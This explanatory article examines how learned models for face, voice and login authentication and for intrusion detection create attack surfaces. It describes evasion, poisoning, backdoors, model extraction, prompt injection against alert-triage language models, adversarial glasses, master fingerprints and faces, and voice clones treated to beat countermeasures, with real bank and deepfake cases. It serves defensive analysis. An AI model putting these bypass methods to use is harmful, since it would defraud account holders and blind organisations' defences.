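# Why AI models in authentication and network monitoring create new attack surfaces for organisations

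## How learned models check identities and watch networks

Organisations use machine learning for authentication, which means checking that people logging in are who they claim to be, and for network monitoring, which means searching computer and network activity for signs of an attack. Both now rely partly on learned models, which are decision rules that software has fitted to example data. Older controls used rules that programmers wrote by hand. Each model adds to the organisation's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can affect a system or get information from it.

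### Checking a face, a voice or a login

A typed password either corresponds to the stored record or it doesn't, but two photographs of the same person, taken a minute apart, differ in light, angle and expression. A face login therefore uses a learned model to measure how closely the faces resemble each other.

The process starts at enrolment, when the user shows their face to the system for the first time. A neural network (a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic units) turns the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, and the system stores the list as the user's template. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of one person produce lists that lie close together and pictures of different people produce lists that lie far apart. Each later login then runs through four steps:

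1. Capture. The camera takes a new picture, and software finds the face and crops it.
2. Liveness check. A separate model estimates whether a living person is in front of the camera, from cues such as depth, skin texture or the response to a request to turn the head.
3. Comparison. The network turns the new picture into a second list, and the software measures how close it lies to the template. A common measure treats the lists as vectors u and v and takes the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way.
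4. Decision. The system accepts the user if the similarity reaches a set value, the threshold.

Voice matching works the same way with a microphone. As a liveness check, the system may ask the speaker to read out a random phrase, which an old recording is unlikely to contain. Liveness checks are meant to stop presentation attacks, in which someone presents a photo, mask or replayed recording to a real sensor. They may do little against injection attacks, which bypass the camera or microphone and feed fake data directly into the system.

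Many logins don't involve a camera, and for these a risk model often works in the background. The model's inputs are whether the device has used the account before, where its internet address places it, the time of day and sometimes the user's typing rhythm. From these it calculates a score for how far the attempt departs from the account's usual pattern. A login from Lisbon forty minutes after one from Singapore scores high, even though nobody wrote a rule about either city. If the score is low, the password is enough. If it is middling, the system requires a second proof, such as a code from the user's phone, and if it is high, the system blocks the attempt.

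### Signatures, classifiers and baselines

The basic tool for network monitoring is the intrusion detection system, software that inspects network or computer activity and raises alerts about suspected attacks. Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a review for a research centre at Georgetown University, date the first such system to 1980. The simplest kind looks for signatures of known attacks. If a piece of malware has been seen contacting a particular website, a defender can write a rule that raises an alert whenever a machine on the network contacts that site. Such rules are fast and rarely wrong, but they provide almost no protection against attacks that nobody has recorded. Malware authors exploit this by writing programs that change their own code with each copy, which gives each copy a new signature. Musser and Garriott cite an estimate that up to 94%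 of malicious programs had traits of this kind in 2018.

A learned classifier uses examples instead of a handwritten list. Spam filtering is a simple case. Engineers collect many emails, label each as spam or legitimate, and split them into words. For every word, they calculate the probability that an email containing it is spam. When a new email arrives, the filter combines the probabilities of its words into a risk score and blocks the email if the score exceeds a preset threshold. Researchers have trained classifiers on labelled network traffic in a similar way since at least 1999, at first with encouragement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

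A 2018 review of several dozen experiments, which Musser and Garriott discuss, suggested that deep learning was not reliably more accurate than decades-older methods at recognising known kinds of attack. Researchers often get the best results from ensembles, groups of models that vote. A classifier trained on past attacks still struggles with new ones because its training data contains no examples of them.

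Anomaly detectors don't need examples of attacks. They build a baseline of normal activity and flag whatever departs from it, so in theory they can catch new kinds of attack. Musser and Garriott report that they can do well on a single machine or user but often do badly across a whole network, where normal traffic varies so much that a baseline tight enough to expose an intruder also flags a lot of legitimate activity. They are also vulnerable to drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs. When millions of employees began working from home in 2020, their companies' baselines no longer matched how people worked, and detectors were much less useful until they had learned new ones. Many organisations run anomaly detection only alongside signatures and classifiers.

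### Scores, thresholds and errors

All these systems share one form. A model f takes an input x and gives it a score, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold t:

s = f(x); act if s ≥ t

For a face login, x is the new picture together with the template, s is their similarity, and the action is to let the person in. For an intrusion detector, x is a connection, a file or an hour of somebody's activity, s is how suspicious it looks, and the action is to raise an alarm. A signature rule can be treated as a model whose only scores are 0 and 1. Some systems set two thresholds and send cases that score between them to a person. An attacker needs a high score to get through the login as someone else, but a low score to avoid raising an alarm on the network.

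Four rates describe how often such a system errs.

- The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that a biometric matcher wrongly accepts: the probability that s ≥ t, given an impostor.
- The false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly rejects: the probability that s < t, given the real user.
- The detection rate is the share of malicious events that raise an alarm.
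- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one.

The threshold links these rates in pairs. In an invented example, a matcher gives scores from 0 to 100. Impostors' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and genuine users' scores follow one with a mean of 70 and the same standard deviation. The pattern these figures produce is general.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
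|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 55 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 0.13% | 15.9% |

At a threshold of 60, the system lets through hardly any impostors but turns away nearly one genuine user in six. Changing the threshold cannot lower both errors at once. To do that, the organisation needs a better model that separates the two curves further. If genuine scores centred on 90 instead of 70, a threshold of 60 would hold both errors to about 0.13%.

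Detectors involve the same trade-off, since a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The organisation still has to choose a point on the curve by deciding how many more missed attacks it will accept in exchange for fewer false alarms for its staff.

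A matcher's error rate also depends on how the organisation uses it. The rates above are for a single comparison, made after the user claims an identity. A door camera that checks each face against all staff templates makes thousands of comparisons. With a false match rate of 0.01% and 10,000 templates, the chance that a stranger matches at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%, if the comparisons are independent.

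### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare next to ordinary activity, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 90 of the malicious events but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Analysts therefore receive about 1,090 alerts a day, of which roughly 8% are real.

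In general, if p is the share of events that are malicious, D the detection rate and A the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)A)

and when p is tiny, A dominates. Raising detection from 90% to a perfect 100% lifts the share of real alerts only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, lifts it to 47%. But the cheap way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, and that lets more attacks through.

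The volume in this example is plausible. Musser and Garriott put the number of events that signal a possible attack at several million a day in some industries, up from several hundred. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,090 alerts would take about 91 hours a day. That would occupy more than eleven people on eight-hour shifts, and most of their time would go on false alarms.

Two things make this result less serious. First, a single break-in usually produces many events, so a detector that misses one in ten may still catch some trace of nearly every intrusion if its misses are scattered. They may not be, since events of one kind tend to be missed together. Second, a false alarm doesn't always do much harm. Fraudulent logins are rare too, so a login risk model also raises most of its alarms over honest people, but they usually just have to type in a six-digit code. In network monitoring, each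 false alarm takes up an analyst's attention. A security detector therefore needs both very few misses and very few false alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this as a particular difficulty of the field and adds that trying to meet all these demands together makes the models susceptible to attack.

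### Language models in the alert queue

Organisations use language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, mainly to cope with the flood of alerts. The models generally work on alerts that detectors have already raised. When an alert comes in, a tool gathers related material, such as log entries (records of activity on a computer), details of the machine and its user, or a suspicious email, and puts it in a prompt with instructions from the tool's maker. The model summarises the alert, gives it a priority and may suggest what to do next.

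Ranking alerts still leaves a threshold. If analysts have time for 200 of the day's 1,090 alerts, the cut-off after the 200th works like t, because nobody will read the alerts below it. A perfect ranking would put all 90 real alerts in the first 200, while a random one would put about 17 there. So a tool bought to help analysts read alerts can determine which attacks they investigate, especially if the organisation lets it close low-priority alerts by itself.

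Unlike the older detectors, language models receive both their instructions and their evidence as text. Outsiders write some of that evidence, such as email subject lines and file names. Prompt injection means placing text in such material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

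### The vocabulary of attacks

The error rates above come from tests on people who make little effort to deceive the system. An ordinary false match happens when a stranger's face resembles the user's, but a deliberate attacker chooses the input to suit the model, so a false match rate of 0.1% does not predict how often such an attacker will succeed. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from work on models that must cope with natural change, which involves no adversary. They also point out that the field is older than the 2014 work on altered images that fooled neural networks, which is commonly believed to have started it. In earlier work on security systems, researchers had already deceived fingerprint readers with fake fingers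 and spam filters with small changes of wording.

The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, sorts attacks on predictive models by their stage and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge. It remains the latest final edition. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, with comments due by 18 December, which concentrates on attacks on agentic systems (AI that takes actions by itself). The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", in line with a September 2026 executive order on federal terminology described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

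Evasion happens after training. The attacker shapes an input so that the trained model misjudges it. In the formula, this moves s to the other side of t without changing f.

Poisoning happens during training and changes f. The attacker adds or alters some of the training data, or directly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Detectors that keep relearning what is normal are exposed to poisoning for as long as they run.

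A backdoor usually comes from poisoning. The model works normally unless the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so routine tests can easily miss the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input.

In model theft, an attacker recovers a model's design or parameters, for instance by sending it many queries and studying the replies. The taxonomy calls this model extraction and classes it as a breach of privacy. With a good enough copy, the attacker can practise evading the original model in private. The taxonomy also covers attacks on availability, which make a model useless or too slow to serve its users.

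How hard it is to attack a model depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its training data. Few real attackers know that much, and researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. A black-box attack uses only the responses the system gives to anyone who queries it. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. In one case especially relevant to security products, the attacker has never seen the model but knows which features of a file or connection it measures.

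How much a black-box attacker learns from each attempt depends on whether the system returns the score s or only the decision. With the score, an attacker can tell whether a small change to the input moved the score closer to the threshold. If the system returns only accept or reject, the attacker has to find the threshold by trial. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as the more restrictive setting, though published attack methods exist for it as well.

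## The argument that relying on these models makes them targets

An organisation that lets a learned model decide who may log in, or which activity deserves an alarm, gives attackers a reason to study the model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) puts it in one line: "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable". The line plays on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In full, the argument runs:

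1. The model's decision lets someone in or keeps an alarm silent.
2. Part of the model's input comes from the attacker.
3. Training fits the model's rule to data, so nobody can read the rule or prove it correct as they could with a short program.
4. The model often keeps learning after the organisation puts it to work.
5. One model or one vendor may guard many organisations.

Conclusion: whoever defeats the model defeats the control that rests on it.

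The conclusion needs only the first premise, because a control that consists of one decision fails when that decision is wrong. Attackers can cause a wrong decision more easily because they supply part of the model's input, the model's rule is fitted to data, and the model keeps learning. Wide use of a model makes causing a wrong decision more profitable. Older controls have some of the same weaknesses.

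| | Password check | Signature rule | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong decision | An impostor gets in | An attack goes unnoticed | An attack goes unnoticed |
| What the attacker supplies | The typed string | The file or traffic | The file or traffic, and sometimes training data |
| Can a person read the rule? | Yes | Usually | Rarely, if the model is large |
| How the rule changes | The user picks a new password | An analyst writes a new rule | Retraining, sometimes automatic |
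| What one success opens | One account, or several if the user reused the password | Any organisation that uses the same rules | Any organisation that uses the same model, and possibly similar ones |

### How far the premises hold

A model is often only part of a defence. If a bank accepts a face and nothing else, an attacker who fools the matcher can get into the account. If a risk model only decides when to ask for a code from the user's phone, an attacker who fools it avoids the code but still needs the password. On a network, a detector that fails to raise an alert gives an intruder who got in some other way more time to work. How much the intruder can do with that time depends on the other defences, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends controls that hold even after the protection on a computer has failed: encryption, a network divided into segments, and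 accounts with no more access than their work requires.

The premise about inputs also applies to password checks, since every login form takes input from strangers. But a password check accepts only one string, while a face matcher accepts any picture that the network converts to numbers close enough to the stored template. If the password is eight random characters from the 94 on a keyboard, a single guess has about one chance in 6 × 10^15 of being right, and knowing how the check works doesn't improve those odds. At a false match rate of 0.1%, one stranger's face in a thousand will match, and an attacker who understands the network can search for a suitable picture instead of trying faces at random. Real passwords are much weaker than random ones, since people choose guessable ones and type them into fake websites.

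Learned models also assume that the data they process in use comes from the same distribution as their training data, which *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) calls the stationarity assumption. An attacker can deliberately violate this assumption, so ordinary accuracy figures don't predict how well a model will perform under attack.

Attackers can also succeed by trying repeatedly. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, reports a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike. Against a detector that catches 99% of attacks, an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, if the tries are independent). Against a live detector, the attacker would set off 99 alarms on average before the first success. But an attacker who has bought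 a copy of the product can make the attempts privately, without alerting the defender.

The premise that a model's rules can't be read is true of large models, but it exaggerates how much they differ from older detectors. A password check takes a few lines of code, which scramble the typed string with a one-way function and compare the result with the stored record. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. Nobody can check a billion parameters this way, a limit that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes for defences against backdoors. A model can therefore be free of programming errors and still misjudge an input that an attacker has chosen well.

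Size is only part of the difficulty. A proof of correctness needs an exact definition of what counts as correct. "Equal to the stored record" is exact, but nobody has an exact definition of "malicious" or "looks like Maria". A reviewer can show that a signature rule flags the files it describes, but not that it flags all malware. Even learned models that are easy to read, such as the word-counting spam filter, make mistakes.

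Hoffman argues that such flaws are also harder to repair than ordinary software bugs, because a developer has to retrain the model instead of rewriting the faulty lines. Retraining may introduce other flaws and can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. He cites two specialists, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who compared existing defences to a game of whack-a-mole, and Tramèr and colleagues, who broke 13 defences that had looked effective.

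His main example from a commercial product offers more mixed evidence. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that an antivirus model made by Cylance strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they added the strings to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% of them as benign. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and claimed in July 2019 to have fixed the flaw shortly after hearing of it. If so, a vendor can fix a particular flaw quickly, but it is much harder to know how many similar flaws remain.

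Only some models keep learning after deployment. A vendor may train a face matcher once and send out new versions like any other software, but an anomaly detector has to keep relearning its baseline. If it learns from live traffic, an intruder can gradually make their own presence look normal. *NCSC AI risk assessment 2026*, which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre wrote for public bodies, warns that AI's behaviour can change as models are updated and meet new data, and that vulnerabilities can emerge after deployment, unlike in traditional systems. That contrast seems too strong, since ordinary software updates introduce flaws too. A self-adjusting baseline is unusual because it can change without an update.

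Organisations that share a vendor are more attractive targets because attackers can reuse one bypass against many of them. If a bypass costs C to find and earns V from each victim, it is profitable once the number of victims exceeds C/V. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns that a weakness in one widely used AI defender could expose many targets at once. He adds that security already relies on a handful of antivirus and cloud companies, and that developers could instruct AI systems to vary their behaviour, which might make shared failures rarer than they are today. Buying from several vendors may help less than it seems to because, as Hoffman points out, an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends that organisations use several models to check each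 other, but for the same reason this raises the attacker's costs only if the models fail on different inputs.

### What is new and what any software brings

Machine learning creates three parts of the attack surface. The first is the decision boundary, which separates inputs that score above the threshold from those that score below it and can run through regions that no developer examined. The second is the training data, since someone who can add files to a shared malware collection can influence the detectors that vendors build from it. The third is the output, since each score or decision helps an attacker locate the boundary or copy the model. A password check also responds to every guess, but a rejection rules out only the string that was tried.

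The other ways to attack these models also work on ordinary software. An attacker can exploit bugs in the servers that run a model, steal the credentials that administrators use to control it, or hack its supplier. *A Marauder's Map* argues that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it, and that the system's security can depend on the model. An attacker who has an administrator's password but knows no machine learning can set a detector's threshold so high that it never raises an alert.

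*Learned Systems Security* (2022) tries to measure how much a learned component changes the attack surface of software that uses machine learning internally to improve its own performance. The researchers looked for weaknesses that come from the learned component and built working exploits for three of them against prominent systems. They found that the attack surfaces of the learned and non-learned versions often differed only subtly, and concluded that some data leakage is inherent when several parties share a learned component. The difference is probably larger for security products, because attackers of the systems they studied can't interact directly with the model, whereas a face login or a malware scanner passes the attacker's input almost straight to it.

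The best-known official warning combines new and old weaknesses. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judges that the growing use of AI across the UK's technology base, particularly in critical national infrastructure, "almost certainly presents an increased attack surface". On the scale that UK government analysts use, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more. The assessment names four techniques that can already exploit AI systems to reach wider systems:

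- direct prompt injection, through the attacker's own messages to the model
- indirect prompt injection, through other material that the model reads
- software vulnerabilities
- supply chain attacks

Only the two kinds of prompt injection are specific to AI, and both target language models. The NCSC was writing about AI systems in general and did not specifically assess face matchers, login risk models or intrusion detectors. The NCSC's warning supports the view that AI gives attackers more ways into a system, but it can't show how often they defeat the models used to protect logins and networks.

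The NCSC repeated the judgement about critical infrastructure in its annual review of November 2026, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed long-tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. He was talking about attackers who use AI, so his remark doesn't show how exposed defensive models are. The NCSC published a newer assessment alongside the review, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028.

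### Why states might attack defensive models

In a January 2021 paper, Hoffman asked what would happen if rival states relied on machine learning to defend their most important networks. He argues that attackers prefer easy routes, such as stealing a password by email, and will go around a machine-learning defence if they can. If they can't, they need to deceive it reliably, which requires knowledge of its design, parameters and training data. Criminals can buy a commercial product and experiment on it, but a military network may use a model that nobody outside has seen, and probing it could alert the defender. The attacker therefore has a reason to break in long before any planned attack, while the model is still in development, and either steal it or sabotage its training. Many developers build on models trained by others, so a backdoor in one of those could reach many targets.

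Defenders face a similar pressure. If they can't make a model robust to every possible deception, they have to choose which ones to prepare for, and the surest way to choose is to find out what the adversary is planning by looking inside its networks. They could then retrain the model against that attack or, more simply, write a traditional signature to detect the adversary's malware.

Each state may see the other's spying as preparation for an attack. In peacetime, this would lead to more intrusions. In a crisis, a government that found an intruder in the systems where it trains its defences could not quickly tell whether those defences still worked, and might strike first.

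Hoffman also describes attacks on trust, which make a detector flag harmless files until its owners lose confidence in it. In 2015 the antivirus company Kaspersky was accused of uploading fake malware samples to VirusTotal, a service vendors use to share information, so that competitors' products would flag legitimate files.

He calls the forecast speculative and a possible worst case. It assumes that machine learning will deliver sophisticated automated defences at scale and that the weaknesses researchers have found will persist, and he does not try to prove either. He also notes that, when he wrote, most defensive models had yet to face systematic attempts to break them in use, and he describes no case in which a state sabotaged one during development.

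Hoffman's reasoning about attackers works best if defences become good. As he acknowledges, an attacker who can deceive a deployed model without inside help has no special need to break in during development. If models become very robust, sabotage at that stage may be one of the few options left. Better models would therefore not remove the incentive to attack, but they might cause attacks to happen earlier.

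### Whether a fallible model still lowers the total risk

Attackers regularly get past the older controls. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four routes: exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and exploitation of remote services. A password check that works as intended still admits an attacker who has stolen the password. Signature rules fail against malware that changes its own code, and *FDM* (2026), a framework for choosing malware-detection methods, lists replacing or reordering a program's instructions as another way to evade them.

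A model that attackers sometimes fool may therefore still be an improvement. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Musser and Garriott's review, machine learning can help defenders detect and rank attacks more accurately and will probably provide incremental gains, but it also brings attack surfaces of its own. The incident figures are weaker evidence than they look, however, because they record how intruders got in, and an organisation may never find out that an intruder also evaded its detector.

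The 2014 study of support vector machines (a type of classifier) posed the useful question, which is whether learning techniques add vulnerabilities that degrade the security of the whole system. To answer it, an organisation has to compare its expected losses with the model and without it:

expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

The calculation has to include any control the organisation removed when it bought the model. Suppose a company faces 1,000 login attempts a year with stolen passwords, and a code sent to the user's phone stops 90% of them. It buys a model that stops 95% of attackers who can't deceive it and none of those who can. If a is the share of attackers who can deceive the model, replacing the code with the model results in 1,000 × (0.05 + 0.95a) break-ins a year. Keeping both results in a tenth as many, provided they fail independently.

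| Attackers who can deceive the model | Code only | Model replaces code | Model added to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 100 | 98 | 10 |
| 20% | 100 | 240 | 24 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

A trial in the first month might well show that the model is twice as good as the code. But replacing the code with the model is better only while fewer than about 5.3% of attackers can fool the model, and that share could rise quickly once somebody sells a working bypass. If the company uses both controls, it is never worse off in this example than with the code alone, even if every attacker can fool the model.

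The example leaves out some risks. Attackers skilled enough to deceive the model may also be good at tricking people out of their codes, in which case the two controls would tend to fail together. The model's software also adds flaws, which may let attackers bypass both controls. The comparison is similar for a network detector, with signature rules and analysts' own log searches in place of the phone code.

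Some controls disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Lohn lists the removal of human weak links as a possible benefit of AI, and the loss of manual controls, backups and human skills as a possible harm. Analysts who no longer investigate unusual activity themselves may be unable to take over when the model fails. An organisation that wants to be able to switch off its model has to keep the older control working and its staff in practice. The comparison should include that expense too.

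## Deceiving models that check faces, voices and login behaviour

How many attackers can deceive a login model depends largely on how much of its input they control. In a remote identity check, they may control all of it. Someone opening a bank account on a phone takes a selfie and a photo of an identity document, and the bank's software compares the two faces. The bank has no earlier template of this person's face, so both pictures come from the applicant. An impostor logging in to an existing account controls less, because the template was made when the real customer enrolled.

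### Where a fake enters the check

Each step of a remote check rests on an assumption that an attacker can break.

| Step | Assumption | How an attacker breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant photographs a document | The portrait shows the document's owner | Alters the portrait on a copy of a real document |
| The camera records a face | A living person is in front of the lens | Holds up a photo, mask or screen (a presentation attack) |
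| The device sends the recording | The recording came from the camera | Replaces the feed behind the camera (an injection attack) |
| The matcher compares the faces | Similar lists of numbers mean the same person | Tunes the input to the way the matcher measures similarity |

A face swap, a video in which software has replaced one face with another, can enter at two of these points. The attacker can play it on a tablet held up to a phone's camera, or use a program that registers itself on a computer as a webcam and sends the video straight to the bank. A liveness model may have learned to recognise the edge of a sheet of paper, the fine grid of a screen or the flatness of a photo. An injected video shows none of these, because no paper or screen was placed in front of a camera.

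A bank that checks voices over the phone receives only sound and doesn't control the caller's microphone. Cloned speech from a loudspeaker therefore reaches the bank in much the same form as cloned speech from a computer connected to the line.

### Why the false match rate says nothing about chosen impostors

Testers usually measure a false match rate by comparing recordings of many different people. These recordings include no clones of a customer's voice, so the rate doesn't measure how often a clone would pass. Two matchers with the same rate could differ greatly in how many clones they accept.

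Suppose a voice matcher accepts one random stranger in 10,000 and a particular kind of voice clone 20% of the time. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is then 1 − 0.9999^n for strangers and 1 − 0.8^n for the clone.

| Attempts | Random strangers | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 49% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 89% |

It would take about 13,400 random strangers to match the clone's chance over six attempts.

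Repeated attempts on the same account may not be independent. If a voice clone fails because the attacker had a poor recording, it will probably fail again. In the extreme case, the attacker can clone the voices of one customer in five well enough and the other four never match, so trying the same account again adds nothing. Locking an account after three failures would then do little, since the attacker could try each of 1,000 customers once and get into about 200 accounts.

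Raising the threshold helps only if clones score clearly lower than genuine users. In the earlier invented example, strangers' scores centred on 30 and genuine users' scores on 70, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. Suppose clones' scores centre on 55 with the same spread. At a threshold of 60, the system accepts 0.13% of strangers but 31% of clones. At a threshold of 70, it accepts only 7% of clones but rejects half of the genuine users. As cloning improves and the clones' scores approach 70, no threshold can separate the two groups, and the system has to look for other signs that the speech is artificial.

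### Glasses that change the answer

A clone needs to resemble the customer in general, but a tuned input needs to do so only by the measure that one network uses, so a human observer may see no resemblance. Sharif and colleagues demonstrated this with printed glasses in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016).

They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network, the white-box case. They took several photos of the person who would wear the glasses and let an algorithm change only the pixels that the frames covered. The algorithm looked for a pattern of colours r that made this total as small as possible:

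Σ L(f(x + r), target) + a·TV(r) + b·P(r)

The sum over x covers several photos of the wearer, so that the pattern still works when the head moves a little. L is small when the network identifies the altered photo as the target. TV measures how abruptly the colours change between neighbouring pixels, which matters because a camera blurs sharp changes. P penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The weights a and b determine how much TV and P count.

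The researchers printed the patterns, attached them to ordinary glasses frames and photographed themselves wearing them. The network identified one man as the actress Milla Jovovich in most of his pictures. Another researcher, who tried to pass as the actor Clive Owen, succeeded in only a small share of his. The attack's success therefore depended on who wore the glasses and whom they wanted to impersonate.

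A liveness check might not help here, because the wearer is a living person in front of a real camera. But the experiment was easier than an attack on a bank. The networks chose among a fixed list of people, whereas a bank's matcher checks whether a face is similar enough to one template. The researchers also knew the networks' parameters and worked in steady indoor light. An outsider could train a substitute network and hope that a pattern that fools it also fools the bank's, but a pattern that transfers in a digital test may fail when it is printed and viewed by a different camera. For most criminals, a face swap is probably simpler, since it requires no knowledge of the matcher.

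### Faces and fingerprints that match many people

An average false match rate can hide large differences between impostors. A face matcher could have a 0.1% rate even if 2% of faces each matched 5% of people, provided the other faces never falsely matched anyone (2% × 5% = 0.1%). An attacker who could find one of those faces would have a 5% chance of matching a randomly chosen victim, fifty times the average, without needing their picture.

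In *MasterPrint* (2017), Roy, Memon and Ross looked for such inputs among fingerprints. A phone's sensor is usually too small for a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if a new partial print matches any of them. A partial print contains less detail than a whole one, which makes accidental matches more likely. The researchers found partial prints that matched many different users and also constructed some artificially. *DeepMasterPrints* (2018) used a neural network to generate complete fingerprint images for the same purpose.

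The risk rises with the number of stored prints. If a phone holds 30 partial prints and each comparison has a false match rate of 0.01%, five random attempts have about a 1.5% chance of unlocking it (1 − 0.9999^150). A master print is more likely to work because the attacker chooses it to match as many people as possible. These studies compared digital images, so a thief would also have to make a physical finger that the sensor accepts.

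*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) extended the idea to faces. An algorithm generated faces, counted how many people in a collection each one matched, and made variations of those that matched the most. It then searched for more faces to match the people the earlier ones had missed. A small set of generated faces matched a large share of the collection.

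Terhörst and colleagues disputed how far this result extends in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022). They argued that master faces generalise poorly to other face recognition models, and that good modern models are not very vulnerable to them. They reasoned that if a network spreads people's lists of numbers evenly over the available space, every face has about the same small number of neighbours, so no single face can match many people. Master faces work where the lists cluster together, as they may in a weak network or for groups that were rare in its training photos. An organisation can therefore reduce this risk considerably by buying a better matcher, but that matcher would still accept a good copy of the victim's face.

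### Cloned voices and the banks that accept them

Modern voice authentication often adds a second model to the matcher, called a countermeasure, which estimates whether the speech came from a person or a machine. A good voice clone fools the matcher because it sounds like the customer. Kassis and Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo, focused on the countermeasure in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023).

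Kassis and Hengartner found that countermeasures against cloned voices relied on traces that speech software leaves in a recording. These traces have little to do with what makes a voice human, so an attacker can remove them without spoiling the imitation. The researchers wrote a program that does this without inside knowledge of the system under attack. Within a handful of attempts, the treated clones got past most of the systems they tested. Amazon's commercial call-centre service resisted individual attempts better than the weaker systems did, but repeated attempts raised the chance of success there too. The study supports the criticism that a detector trained on existing fakes may learn the faults of the software that made them. A developer can retrain the detector on the treated clones, but it will then learn the faults of those clones.

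Journalists have since tried the attack on real banks. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, used an AI copy of his own voice to get through the automated voice check at Lloyds Bank in Britain. Some of his first attempts failed, and he also had to give his date of birth. A BBC reporter passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax with a clone of her own voice in November 2024. Both reporters had an advantage over a criminal because they could make clean recordings of their own voices and knew their own account details. But a criminal can collect speech from videos or phone calls, and a date of birth is often easy to find.

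Lloyds defended its system by saying that voice checks were more secure than traditional questions about a customer's personal details. That may well be true of most fraud, because anyone who has stolen answers can use them, whereas a voice clone still requires a recording and some effort. This advantage shrinks as cloning gets cheaper, and it is not a reason to rely on a voice alone.

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as sufficient to move large sums, and called this crazy. He did not say how many. After the Waterloo study, Hengartner advised companies that rely on voice alone to add other forms of authentication.

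### Face swaps in Murcia and Amsterdam

In August 2026 Spain's National Police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia whom they accuse of impersonating people in video identity checks. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) reports 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 citizens. The attempts targeted a company that issues electronic certificates for signing documents digitally. The police say he wanted the signatures for later financial fraud.

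According to the police, he appeared in the company's video calls holding a forged identity card while software changed his face to match the photo on the card. He had placed household spotlights with coloured bulbs around him and tilted the card so that the light imitated the shine of the official holograms. The imitation holograms mattered as much as the swapped face, because they targeted the only part of the check that linked the face to an official record.

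The scheme failed when the software lagged for about a second. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* describes how the mask vanished from the screen and the company's security staff saw the man's own face. The company had also noticed a series of suspicious requests, and investigators later traced more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, most of them registered under stolen identities.

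The police account shows that a criminal used a live face swap against a remote check in which staff watched the video. It mentions no automated face matcher, so it doesn't show that an AI model accepted the face. The police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded.

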